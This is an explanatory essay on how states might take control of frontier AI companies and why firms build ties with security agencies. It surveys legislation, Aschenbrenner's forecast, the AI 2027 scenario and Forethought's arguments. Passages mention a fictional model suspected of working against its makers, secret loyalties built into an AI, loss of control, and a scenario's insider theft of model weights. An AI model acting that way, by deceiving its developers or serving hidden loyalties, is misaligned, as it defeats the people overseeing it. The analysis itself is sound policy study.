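# Government takeover of private AI companies, and how companies respond by building ties with security agencies

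## What it means for a state to take over an AI company

A state takes over an AI company when it gains the final say over how the company develops, uses or releases its models. It can do this through nationalization, which transfers the company or its assets into state ownership. It can also leave the company in private hands and control it through contracts, rules and rights of access. The companies in question are frontier AI developers, which train models at or near the current limit of capability. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

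For years, mostly scenario writers, AI safety researchers and officials in classified meetings discussed the possibility of a government takeover of AI companies. It became a public issue in February 2026, when the Pentagon clashed with Anthropic over which military uses the company would permit for its Claude models. Soon afterwards, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had felt the threat of nationalization "behind a lot of the questions" people were asking him online, according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*. In June, Alex Karp, the head of the defense software contractor Palantir, said he had been telling other technology executives for six months that "we're going to be nationalized" (Fortune, 2026). Some observers believe that AI companies build ties with defense and intelligence agencies partly to make a takeover less likely.

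### Ownership and control

Shares normally carry votes, which give their owner influence, but a government can own part of a company without controlling it, or control a company it doesn't own. The US government's stake in the chipmaker Intel is close to ownership without control. Under a 2025 agreement, the government paid $8.9 billion for about 9.9 percent of the common stock and received no board seat, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. In *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, Kalash (2026) proposes stricter limits for AI companies. The state would share in the profits, but its stake would sit in a separate fund, with voting rights capped or suspended and no special power to direct what a model produces.

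The opposite case arose in June 2026, when the US government directed Anthropic, a company in which it held no stake, to restrict access to a model called Fable 5. *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, published in The Cairo Review that month, uses the episode to argue that the word "nationalization" hides the real issue, which is who has custody of a frontier system, who may use it and who decides on its release. Formal seizure of a company is the most extreme of a wide range of measures.

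A government can often get what it wants from an AI company by controlling it without owning it. Defense and intelligence officials want the best models on secure networks, on terms they can influence, and they want to keep dangerous capabilities away from adversaries. The state can achieve both aims without running a consumer software business or collecting its profits.

Taking ownership is also expensive and slow. The Cairo Review lists the questions that a direct takeover would raise (compensation, corporate governance, liability, intellectual property, antitrust and the Constitution) and describes a quick resolution as doubtful. A new owner would presumably inherit the company's debts and contracts as well. According to *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion piece in Common Dreams, Anthropic has committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure over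 the coming decade and cannot cancel about 80 percent of it. Kalash also points to a conflict of interest, since a government that owns part of an AI company may become less willing to investigate it or to enforce competition and liability law against it.

These reasons favor government control, but they don't rule out ownership. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, the security writer Schneier argues for ownership on grounds that have little to do with military command. He would split each company in two, managing its research like the national laboratories and running its computing as a regulated utility, like water or electricity. *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, opposes both outright ownership and "soft" forms such as equity stakes. It argues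 that both rest on the mistaken belief that AI is too important to leave to competitive markets.

Legal cost and delay will matter a lot to officials who regard AI as one important industry among several, but would matter much less to a president who believed that a private company was about to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work. The Cairo Review article argues that private ownership under growing state control is the more likely outcome, unless AI capability jumps suddenly. Researchers have called this gradual growth of state control "soft nationalization".

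### What there is to control

An AI company's most portable asset is its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy and enough computers can run the model. A state that wanted only to use an existing model, or to keep it from a rival, could therefore focus on the weights.

Computing capacity is harder to move. A developer needs data centers both to train a model and to serve it to customers, and rents much of this capacity from other companies. A government can influence the supply through chips, electricity and permits, or by directing capacity to its own work.

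Staff present a different problem because they can resign. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, the blogger jhallard emphasizes tacit knowledge, the know-how that researchers have never written down. A state could keep running a seized model without the people who trained it, but it might not be able to build the next one. The Cairo Review makes the same point about China, where a nationalized lab that lost its best researchers could fall behind even with privileged access to state computers.

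A state may also want to set the direction of research. The US Atomic Energy Commission, established in 1946, put nuclear weapons ahead of electricity generation, a choice that OODA Loop, a technology and security website, criticizes and cites as a warning for AI. A state might similarly direct an AI company to do secret development work for the armed forces. It might also want to slow research down. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a powerful new model to develop the next one.

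Anthropic and the Pentagon quarreled over permitted uses of the company's AI. Anthropic accepted lawful national-security work but refused to allow mass domestic surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The military argued that a supplier should have no standing veto over lawful uses.

The last item is the decision to release a model. Anthropic withheld Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, from the general public and gave it only to selected technology companies and organizations responsible for critical software. The Cairo Review argues that the company thereby conceded the main premise of state control, that some capabilities are too consequential for an ordinary product launch. That seems too strong, because a company can believe that someone must hold a model back without believing that the state should do it. By late 2026, however, Amodei had come most of the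 way to accepting that role for the state. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which he published on November 30, proposed, among other measures, giving the government authority to block models that fail independent safety tests, as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reported.

### Forms of control, from weakest to strongest

The list below runs from measures that only inform the state to measures that put it in charge.

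1. Reporting duties. The developer must tell officials what it is building. President Biden's executive order of 2023 required developers of powerful models to share safety-test results and information about large computing clusters.
2. Pre-release access. Officials test or use a model early. President Trump's order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* in the Federal Register (2026), invites developers to provide a model up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.
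3. Procurement conditions. The government buys only on its own terms. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a finding that restricts the use of a supplier in defense work.
4. Priority orders. The company must accept the government's contracts. The Pentagon threatened Anthropic with the Defense Production Act, a law of 1950 that gives the president this power over goods he designates as critical.
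5. A veto or shareholding. The state acquires a voice inside the company. Kim, in *Why we need a TVA for AI*, describes proposals for golden shares, small special holdings that would let a government veto decisions when public safety is at risk.
6. Operation by contract. The state owns the facilities and a private firm runs them. The Atomic Energy Commission worked with private companies to build bombs after it took over the wartime plants.
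7. Full ownership. The state owns the enterprise and runs it. The Tennessee Valley Authority, the federal power corporation from which Kim takes his title, is an example.

The ranking is approximate. A small stake without a board seat, like the one in Intel, is fifth on the list but may give less control than a priority order or even a large customer's purchasing terms. A government can also skip steps, stop or reverse course. In January 2025, Trump revoked Biden's order and its testing and reporting requirements, as the law firm Linklaters notes in *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security*.

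Voluntary measures can also become stronger without any change in their wording, because a developer that fears losing contracts or goodwill may treat a request as an order. The month before the June order, Google and Microsoft agreed to give the government access to their models, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*. Lawyers at Ropes & Gray warn in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) that companies could come to feel bound by review periods and a list of trusted partners. The Cairo Review cites reports that several AI executives already believe the government expects early access and regular consultation.

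The Cairo Review's forecast for the United States has three stages. In the first, the government gains visibility through reports and evaluations. In the second, it attaches conditions to training runs and some releases. The third is operational integration, with classified development work, secure facilities and priority access to hardware and power. In this forecast, outright nationalization becomes a serious option only if those stages disappoint the government, or after a crisis.

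### Who can give or refuse what in the United States

The White House can start or cancel a federal program by executive order, and it can offer or withhold political support for a developer. It has less power to bind companies without Congress. Trump's June order expressly rules out any mandatory license or preclearance for new models. On September 29, six technology companies signed an accord with him covering internal controls, audits and outside evaluation, but it is voluntary, as the law firm Crowell & Moring explains in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

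In October Trump added a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate AI policy ("super intelligence" is his administration's new official term for AI). Its chair, Jay Clayton, is the director of national intelligence, and one of its three vice chairs is the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. This gives intelligence and defense officials a large part in drafting the advice on how to oversee the industry. Clayton has said that the group is considering mandatory incident reports, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026). Such a requirement would bring back a reporting duty in another form.

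The Pentagon can offer contracts and access to classified networks, and it can shut a supplier out of defense work. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government networks, has acquired a more unusual position as both an examiner and a user of commercial models. Under the June order, its director decides which models are capable enough at cyber operations to count as "covered frontier models". Press reports that month suggested that the NSA was using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks, and the Cairo Review states that Anthropic had placed engineers inside the agency.

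The Commerce Department gives AI companies a civilian channel to the government. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluates models under voluntary agreements with developers, and its Bureau of Industry and Security began writing reporting rules for advanced models and computing clusters under Biden. The June order leaves Commerce with a consulting role, through its standards institute, and gives the leading roles to the Treasury, the Pentagon (through the NSA), and the Department of Homeland Security (through its cybersecurity agency).

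Congress can create a binding power to license or halt AI models, which the June order disclaims. *AI leaders beg* (Ya Libnan, 2026) reported that Congress had passed no such law by early December 2026. Amodei wants one because voluntary restraint does not bind competitors. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan regulatory capture because small firms cannot absorb the fixed costs that large laboratories can. A bill from Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders would ban superintelligent AI, and a draft by Senator Marsha Blackburn mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures".

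Courts can block an unlawful order or make the government pay for property it takes, but they offer less protection against informal pressure. The June order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government, so a developer that disputed the NSA director's judgment of its model could not base a lawsuit on the order itself.

Cloud providers are private companies, but they can provide or withhold the computing power a model runs on, and they see some of what happens on their machines. Public reports indicate that in the Fable 5 episode, Amazon Web Services alerted officials to a possible way around the model's safeguards. Anthropic maintained that the problem was limited and did not justify broad restrictions. The Cairo Review concludes that cloud providers may come to act almost as regulators, in a three-way relationship with developers and the state.

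### Four possible triggers

The Cairo Review proposes four triggers that would move Washington towards operational integration or beyond it. They are one analyst's judgment and come without probabilities, but they are specific enough to compare with events.

The first trigger is a capability threshold. A model might cross it by finding unknown software flaws, making biological engineering much easier or pursuing long research projects on its own. Pressure for a takeover would be greatest if the developer admitted that general release was unsafe. The author regards Mythos as an early version of this trigger. Companies have some influence over it, because graver warnings from their leaders about a model strengthen the argument for exceptional state authority.

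The second risk is loss of visibility. The government might learn too late about a major training run, a jump in capability or a deployment, or might be unable to evaluate it independently. Reporting duties and pre-release access both reduce this risk, so a developer that wants to stay independent has a reason to accept them voluntarily.

American companies have little control over geopolitical shocks. Examples include a Chinese breakthrough, a major loophole that lets a rival use computing capacity abroad, and evidence that a rival has integrated frontier models into its military or intelligence systems in a way that threatens the American lead.

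The remaining trigger is military dependence. If frontier models become central to cyber operations, targeting, logistics or strategic warning, the state will demand assured access and the right to override the developer. Working with security agencies may protect a company by earning it allies in government and removing a reason for coercion, but each system the armed forces come to depend on also makes the state less willing to accept a later refusal by the company.

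## The forecast of a government-run AI project and the dispute over its safety

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the best-known forecast of a government takeover in June 2024. In *The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would have some form of project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. He expected superintelligence to follow within a few years and thought it absurd that the government would let a San Francisco start-up develop it. He was mainly predicting what officials would do, but he also argued that they would be right to do it.

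### From frightening demonstrations to a merger

Aschenbrenner expected that by 2025 or 2026 AI would beat people with doctorates at raw problem solving and earn large technology companies more than $100 billion a year. He expected AI agents to begin automating software engineering and other office jobs by 2027 or 2028. Each advance would make AGI harder to dismiss, until leading scientists, executives and officials agreed that it was close.

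He expected that a demonstration of AI's abilities would frighten people at some point. A model might help novices make biological weapons, or hack critical systems on its own. News that Chinese spies had infiltrated the leading laboratories could have a similar effect. He thought the mood in Washington would turn somber around 2026 or 2027, and that officials would then ask whether the country needed an AGI version of the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb.

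Aschenbrenner expects the government to respond to AI as it did to the Covid pandemic, late and clumsily at first and then abruptly. In late February 2020 the mayor of New York was still encouraging people to go to Broadway shows. Within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated more than 10 percent of GDP.

In the last step the companies join "voluntarily," a word he puts in quotation marks. The Pentagon might work with the developers as it does with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. Cloud providers, AI developers and the government might form a joint venture, with Congress paying for chips and electricity, while a few hundred core researchers moved to a secure site. He thinks literal nationalization, with researchers on the military's payroll, is possible but not necessary. Once the dangerous period had passed, the companies could sell civilian products, as Boeing sold the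 707 airliner after building bombers.

The Boeing comparison fits poorly. Boeing and Lockheed Martin are separate companies that compete for contracts, and the Pentagon does not run Boeing's airliner business. Aschenbrenner's project would merge rivals and put their most important work under a single chain of command, which would be a takeover even if private investors kept every share. He does point out, however, that private firms make parts for nuclear weapons but may never possess an assembled one. Compared with that arrangement, his project would leave a great deal to private companies.

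By late 2026, Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos and Trump's Super Intelligence Force partly matched the early steps in Aschenbrenner's forecast, but the leading developers were still separate rivals. His prediction of growing official alarm has so far been more accurate than his prediction of a merger, though his forecast runs to 2028.

### The White House and Beijing in AI 2027

AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and three co-authors published in April 2025, works through the same pressures month by month. It mainly follows two fictional AI developers, OpenBrain in the United States and DeepCent in China. It draws on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants act out the decisions of governments and companies.

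In this story China nationalizes first. By mid-2026 it has only about 12 percent of the world's AI computing power, and DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain. China's leader responds by making the country's AI companies share information. Over the following year the best researchers join a collective led by DeepCent, which moves into a secure zone beside the Tianwan nuclear power plant. The collective already uses almost half of China's AI computing power, and more than 80 percent of new chips go to the zone. China pools its chips because a country with too few gains more from doing so than a country with plenty.

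The American government hesitates for longer. In February 2027 OpenBrain shows officials a model called Agent-2, which hacks almost as well as the best humans and can run as thousands of copies. Someone suggests nationalizing the company, and a staffer writes a memo with options ranging from business as usual to full nationalization. The president's advisers, who are technology executives, warn him that nationalization would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs". He only adds security requirements to OpenBrain's Pentagon contract. China steals the model soon afterwards, and the White House places military and intelligence staff on the company's security team.

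By May the Pentagon contract requires a security clearance for everyone who works on OpenBrain's models. In August, with AI now doing most of the AI research, the White House draws up a plan to use the Defense Production Act to take the data centers of OpenBrain's American competitors and give them to OpenBrain. This would raise OpenBrain's share of world computing power from 20 percent to 50 percent. The White House keeps the plan in reserve in case China threatens the American lead. Kokotajlo and Lifland add in a note that the plan would be a political and legal nightmare if the competing chief executives resisted, and suggest that the government might win them over by including them. In one of the scenario's two endings, the executives accept token payments for their computers, file no lawsuits and take places in the merged organization.

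In October a whistleblower reveals that OpenBrain's newest model may be working against its makers. The government responds by expanding the contract again, this time to create an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders. The government considers replacing the company's chief executive but backs down when employees protest.

Up to that point the state has gained a place in OpenBrain's management without buying or seizing the company. OpenBrain briefs the White House early because AI 2027 treats the executive branch as the only body that could stop it, and Congress and the courts as too slow, too divided and too poorly informed. In July 2027, when competitors lobby for rules to slow OpenBrain down, the president's support protects it. That support doesn't protect the company from the president's own demands, which grow with every briefing.

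The events in AI 2027 are fictional, and the scenario does not estimate the probability of nationalization. It presents 2027 as the single most likely year for AGI, with its forecasters' median estimates somewhat later, and warns that their uncertainty rises sharply after 2026. In July 2025, the forecasters moved their median date for an AI that outperforms the best human programmers, a key milestone, a year and a half later. The scenario is more useful for showing how a government that considers seizure premature can still tighten a contract several times in one year.

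### Total nationalization as a last resort

The August 2024 paper that introduced the term "soft nationalization" describes Aschenbrenner's project as possible but not the most likely outcome. It predicts that the government will choose from thirteen groups of measures, including oversight, limits on customers, personnel rules, cybersecurity requirements and shareholdings, and add more as its security concerns grow. It predicts total nationalization only if combinations of these measures fail.

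Their reasons are partly ideological. Since the 1980s American policymakers have tended to prefer private management to public, and many credit competition for the country's lead in AI. The companies' size and structure would also make a takeover difficult. Google, Microsoft and Meta were each worth more than $1 trillion and had integrated their AI laboratories into the rest of their businesses. Nvidia, which supplied about 80 percent of AI chips, was worth about $3 trillion. Google DeepMind would be hard to detach from Google, but OpenAI and Anthropic are separate companies whose main business is AI, so a government could take over either without breaking up a larger business.

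Critics of this view reply that such obstacles would not stop a government that feared superintelligence, and that it could set up an arrangement that differed from nationalization only in name. Defenders partly concede this, but answer that policymakers would need perhaps three to five years to become as worried as AI researchers are, and would try weaker measures in the meantime. The two sides therefore disagree largely about how fast AI will progress, since slower progress would give officials time to find out whether contracts and rules give them enough control.

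Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, also disputes that a single project is inevitable. Its paper *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines three reasons for expecting one.

Cost is the most familiar reason to expect a single AGI project. As training becomes more expensive, fewer companies can afford it, but the number doesn't necessarily fall to one. If AGI brings in total revenue R, each project costs C, and *n* projects share the revenue equally, each breaks even as long as R is at least *n* × C. Two projects can therefore survive if revenue is more than double the cost of one. Antitrust law also works against a monopoly.

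The leading company might also use AI to speed up its own research until no competitor can catch up. Forethought takes this possibility seriously but thinks regulation could prevent it. The government could require the leader to sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best, or to sell competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power used for its best.

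The remaining reason, Aschenbrenner's, is national security. Forethought also expects heavy government involvement, but notes that defense contracts and public-private partnerships allow this while several projects continue. This seems a fair criticism of *The Project*, which gives good reasons for the state to become deeply involved but much weaker ones for combining all the companies.

### "Potential nationalization" in official texts

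In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended that Congress establish and fund a program like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI. On September 29, 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. It would create a program in the Department of Energy to test models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The program would also develop options for government oversight, including "potential nationalization", in case superintelligence seemed likely to arise.

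The clause calls for options but gives nobody the power to carry them out. Other parts of the bill would affect companies much sooner. A developer would have to hand over its code, training data and model weights on request, and could not release a model without complying. The minimum fine would be $1 million a day. Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, described this as requiring developers to submit models for testing and approval. The bill is somewhat narrower, because it requires participation and disclosure but sets no standard that a model must meet.

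The bill also defines superintelligence rather broadly. A system qualifies if it can work autonomously for long stretches, match or exceed people at most tasks, and potentially modify itself in ways that could let it escape human control. Many researchers would call such a system AGI, so the Energy Department might have to draft options for nationalization well before anyone builds an AI far beyond human ability.

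Senator Marsha Blackburn included a similar program in a much larger draft, which her office published on March 18, 2026 with *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. The draft is nearly 300 pages long and combines proposals from colleagues in both parties, according to Roll Call's *AI draft bill would revamp online landscape* (2026). The Foundation for American Innovation, a technology policy think tank, attacked the draft's "flirtations with AI company nationalization" in *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026).

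The *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section*, from Senator Blackburn's office, describes the program as a way to evaluate systems and collect data on dangers such as loss of control. It doesn't mention nationalization, which Blackburn would presumably have advertised if she wanted to campaign for a takeover. The two texts show that legislators are willing to have officials study nationalization, which is far short of majority support for it.

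### Protection against theft

Aschenbrenner argues that security alone is almost enough to justify a government project. If China can copy a model's weights, the American lead disappears, and the American developer's precautions lose their value because China can run the model without them. In Situational Awareness, he doubts that any private company could withstand a full effort by Chinese intelligence. Adequate protection would require extreme vetting, constant monitoring of staff, work in secure rooms and physical defense of the data centers.

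AI 2027 describes how such a theft might happen. The attackers use an insider's administrator credentials to copy about 4 percent of the model from each of roughly 25 servers, and finish in less than two hours. Government personnel then help OpenBrain secure its systems, and the company remains private. This is close to Forethought's reply that the government could provide strong security to several companies, or require it of them, without merging them.

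The government has its own record of security failures. The Foundation for American Innovation counts 159 successful intrusions at the Department of Energy between 2010 and 2014. Russian intelligence compromised some of the department's business networks in 2020, and in July 2025 foreign hackers breached a Kansas City plant that makes most of the non-nuclear parts for American nuclear weapons. These cases are good evidence against sending copies of every frontier model's weights to a civilian department. They are weaker evidence against a purpose-built project on isolated networks, and they don't show whether AI companies would have done better against the same attackers.

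Forethought also points out that a single combined project would have fewer systems to defend and more money to defend them, but would attract earlier and more serious attacks. If it grew large enough, it might employ more people and occupy more buildings than the separate projects would have, giving spies more ways in. Forethought guesses that a merger would do more to keep weights from terrorists and weaker states than from China, which has the skill and the strongest motive to steal them.

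The security argument therefore supports a large role for the intelligence agencies, but a single project only if the agencies cannot protect several developers at once. Forethought sees no reason in principle why they couldn't, but admits that its researchers are not security experts.

### Chain of command and the danger of a coup

Aschenbrenner's political argument is that nobody elected the chief executives of AI companies, and that a private company with superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government. He adds that democracies long ago decided that elected governments should control the most powerful weapons. He writes in Situational Awareness that the special governance structures of AI companies "collapsed the first time they were tested", while courts, laws and officers who refuse illegal orders have restrained the American armed forces for centuries.

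This is a strong objection to leaving superintelligence under a chief executive's sole command. It is a less convincing argument for concentrating it in the government, because the safeguards Aschenbrenner praises depend on people. A president who wants to seize power illegally needs soldiers, officials and engineers to cooperate, and any of them can refuse. Aschenbrenner notes that a chief executive planning a coup would not need the company's employees, since AI would have replaced most of them. A president with a government project would not need people's cooperation either, if AI had also taken over much of the work of the armed forces and the civil service.

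Forethought regards this as the main danger of centralization. A single project would have no competitors with similar systems, and fewer outsiders would have the expertise to notice wrongdoing. A small group could more easily build secret loyalties into an AI, meaning hidden dispositions to serve particular people. A single project would also be closer to the president than any of several companies could be, because a president has limited time.

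A monopoly would also have less reason to share its best AI systems and could keep them for itself. Competing companies sell theirs to keep up with each other, which gives customers around the world some of the power of advanced AI.

Supporters of a government project can answer that Congress could limit it by law, for example by barring it from political lobbying or letting many companies adapt and sell its models. Forethought responds that a powerful project could later persuade or force politicians to reverse these policies, whereas a company facing competitors has to keep selling to survive.

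Leaving AI in private hands does not remove the danger either. In a note to one of their endings, Kokotajlo and Lifland imagine that company leaders might justify taking control by telling themselves they must act before the president orders the AIs to be loyal to him personally, while the president might justify it by telling himself that nobody voted for the chief executive. Both concerns have merit, which is a reason to worry about any arrangement that leaves only one center of power.

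### Racing, and room to slow down

A government in charge of all American AI development could delay a dangerous training run more easily than a private company could, because it wouldn't have to worry about a domestic competitor overtaking it. Aschenbrenner imagines officials deciding whether to wait three months when safety tests look ambiguous. He thinks ordinary regulation would be too slow when the situation is changing every week.

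Forethought agrees that a single project would reduce racing between Western companies, but expects a smaller benefit because teams inside one project can race each other and regulation could restrain separate companies. Competition also helps safety in some ways, since companies scrutinize each other's systems, publish safety research to look responsible, and try to sell safer products to customers who can recognize them.

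Another argument for a single project is that each attempt to build AGI is like a draw from an urn that contains some disasters. If each of *n* projects has an independent probability *p* of losing control of its AI with catastrophic results, the probability of at least one catastrophe is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 5 percent, a figure chosen only for illustration, the risk is 5 percent with one project and about 19 percent with four. On these assumptions, a single project would be safer than four unless centralization raised its risk above about 19 percent.

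The assumption that the projects would fail independently is doubtful. Frontier developers use similar methods and would probably share many blind spots, so if one failed, the others might well fail too. The risk from four projects would then be closer to the risk from one. A single project would also train a series of models, each with its own chance of failure.

The effect on the American lead over China is harder to predict. Pooling American computers would speed up American development, and a larger lead would give the United States more time to pause later. In AI 2027, the plan to seize competitors' data centers would increase OpenBrain's computing power from two to five times DeepCent's. Forethought lists several ways this advantage could shrink. Bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas could slow the American project, while China might centralize in response, try harder to steal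 the weights, or blockade Taiwan to cut off chip supplies. A government that had justified the merger as a way to beat China would also find it politically awkward to stop and run tests.

How much an American merger would provoke China depends on whether China has already centralized its own AI development. If it has done so for its own reasons, as in the scenario, a merger would give it less new reason to accelerate. If its companies are still competing with each other, an American Manhattan Project could unite them.

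The scenario also gives a reason to doubt that officials would use their power to slow development. In October 2027, worried researchers ask the Oversight Committee to stop using the suspect model. Others reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent is only two months behind. The scenario then splits into two endings, one in which development slows and one in which the race continues, and government representatives sit on the committee in both.

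### Secrecy and outside scrutiny

In AI 2027, security measures meant to keep out spies also keep out critics. When OpenBrain's staff need security clearances, some foreigners and people with suspect political views lose their positions. Employees sympathetic to AI safety lose theirs too, because the government fears they might become whistleblowers. OpenBrain had agreed to share its models with Britain's AI safety institute before deployment, but it defined deployment to exclude use inside the company, so the institute learns nothing about the new models. The public finds out about the most dangerous model only through a leak.

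Some of this secrecy begins before the government is much involved. OpenBrain itself decides not to release Agent-2 and limits who knows its full abilities. According to the notes by Kokotajlo and Lifland, those who know are about 200 company researchers, only ten of whom work on alignment (making an AI pursue the goals its developers intend), and 50 officials. A private developer that keeps its best model for internal use can be almost as closed as a state laboratory. After a takeover, laws on classified information would also apply, and an employee who talked to a newspaper could face prison as well as dismissal.

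Aschenbrenner is aware of the problem, noting that neither Congress nor the vice president knew about the Manhattan Project. He suggests that the Senate should confirm the key officials of an AI project. Classified assessments by independent third parties, as proposed in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, are another partial remedy. Assessors with clearances could catch technical mistakes that the project's staff had missed. They would be less useful if the government ignored their findings, because they could not tell the public.

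### Which kind of project, and when

Forethought judges, with little confidence, that centralization is "probably net bad", mainly because it concentrates power. That judgment depends partly on how likely one thinks AI is to escape human control. Forethought's researchers put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 percent, a lower estimate than many people in the field give. Someone who put it at 50 percent might accept a greater risk of dictatorship in exchange for even a modest reduction in the risk of losing control.

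Forethought also thinks that the quality of a government project matters more than whether there is one project or several. A cautious design would restrict the central project to initial model training and safety testing, and require it to give private companies access to models close to its best, which they could adapt and sell. If there were several projects, each might instead need a central body's approval before trying to train a much more capable model. That would preserve competition in products while giving the state a say over the most dangerous step.

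Allies could provide another check. Aschenbrenner cites the Quebec Agreement of the Second World War, in which Britain and the United States pooled their work on nuclear weapons and promised not to use them against third parties without each other's consent. He would include Britain for Google DeepMind, and Japan and South Korea for their place in the chip supply chain. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) goes further and considers AGI built jointly by several governments, though Forethought describes most of the series as unfinished work it does not plan to continue. Requiring a partner's consent would restrain an American president only if the partner held something the project needed, such as chips or a copy of the weights.

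The two sides differ most on timing. Aschenbrenner argues that if a government project is inevitable, it should start early, because officials will need a couple of years to improve security and combine rival companies into a working organization. Forethought agrees that an inevitable project should start early, but denies that one is inevitable. If Forethought is right, a government that rushed to centralize would create the concentration of power Forethought fears most, and the merger it was preparing for might never have been necessary.

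## Why an AI company might seek ties with security agencies

If officials try contracts and rules before they seize anything, an AI company has time to influence what they do next. It can do this by becoming useful to the people who would otherwise press for a takeover. Its ties with security agencies might include paid work, early access to its models, regular briefings, engineers stationed inside an agency, and former officials on its staff or board. Such ties could make a takeover less likely, but some could also make it more tempting or easier to carry out.

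### Buying or taking control

A government that wants something from an AI company can sign a contract for it or take control of the company. Taking control is costly because of compensation, lawsuits, delay, political opposition and damage to the company itself. Suppose the government takes over when

value of control − value of a contract > cost of taking control.

The following figures are illustrative. If control is worth 100 to the government, a contract is worth 60, and the downsides of taking control come to 30, the government takes over the company because the extra 40 it gains from control outweighs the downsides. If closer ties raise the contract's value to 80, the extra gain falls to 20 and the government leaves the company alone. But the same ties may also put cleared staff and secure servers in place, which would make a takeover easier. If that reduces the downsides to 15, the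 government takes over after all.

In this example, the ties reduce the government's net benefit from a takeover from 10 to 5, but that isn't enough to stop it. If the ties had lowered the cost of a takeover by more than they raised the contract's value, the company would have been worse off than without them. Real officials don't have figures like these, and the Pentagon, the White House and the Treasury would probably disagree about all of them.

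Control is worth more than a contract mainly because no contract covers everything. Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997) argue in *The Proper Scope of Government* that if a contract could cover everything, it would not matter who owned a prison or an arms factory, because the government could give a contractor the same instructions it gives its own employees. In practice, the owner decides whatever the contract leaves open, a power economists call residual control rights.

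In their model, a manager can work on cutting costs, which also lowers quality, or on improving quality. A private owner can cut costs without asking anyone, so he ignores the harm to quality. He must negotiate with the government to be paid for an improvement, and keeps half the gain. A public employee needs permission for both kinds of change, which prevents harmful savings, but he usually has less reason to innovate because the government can replace him. In the model, private supply is therefore better where innovation matters and a contract can protect quality. Public ownership is better where cost cutting does nearly as much harm as good and innovation would bring little gain.

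Hart and colleagues conclude that private companies should make weapons, since the buyer can specify how a weapon must perform and benefits greatly from better designs. They think the government should run foreign policy and the armed forces itself, because its needs change unpredictably and a contractor could demand a high price for each change. In their most extreme example, a company that owned the country's nuclear weapons could withhold them in an emergency until the government paid. A general might try the same thing, but the government could dismiss him on suspicion, whereas it could not act against the company until the company clearly broke its contract.

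An AI model that an agency buys to find software flaws is like a weapon, because the agency can test it and wants a better one next year. A model that the armed forces use for planning, intelligence and logistics, in ways nobody foresaw when signing the contract, raises the problems of a privatized foreign policy. Officials would then care a great deal about who decides on new uses.

The evidence for the theory is thin and comes mostly from prisons. In one Tennessee comparison, a private prison reported 214 injuries over fifteen months, while two state prisons reported 21 and 51, but the prisons may have counted injuries differently. Hart and colleagues also assume that the supplier has no other customer, which is untrue of the large AI companies. Their theory helps explain why an official might find a contract inadequate, but it cannot predict a takeover because it addresses what a government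 should own rather than what it will try to take.

### Five ways ties could protect a company

A company can protect itself from takeover most directly by supplying what the state needs under contract. An agency has less to gain from taking control of the company if it can already run the newest model on its classified networks and get prompt technical help. The company could also promise to maintain service in a crisis, or agree on a procedure for settling disputes about new uses. These promises may matter more than a low price because they cover the situations in which officials would most want to own the company. A developer that refuses certain uses outright can offer only part of this reassurance.

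If a company lets security agencies test its models early and tells them about training runs in advance, officials don't need to take control just to find out what it is doing. Regular contact also lets the company correct false rumors before officials act on them. But a briefing on a dangerous new ability could alarm officials more than the rumors did and strengthen the case for taking control.

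Agencies that depend on a company may defend it inside the government. If the White House proposed a takeover, officials who used the company's models every day could warn that it would disrupt their work. The US Defense Department opposed attempts to break up AT&T, the telephone company, partly because of the company's defense work. An agency's support is most useful when another part of the government threatens the company. It helps much less if the president has already decided on a takeover or if the agency itself wants control.

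A company that gets security help from the state can answer the charge that private companies cannot protect their models from foreign spies. Agencies can vet employees, test a company's defenses and pass on warnings about hackers. An agency that helped design the defenses would also share the blame if a model were stolen, which gives it a reason to argue for improving the arrangement rather than replacing it.

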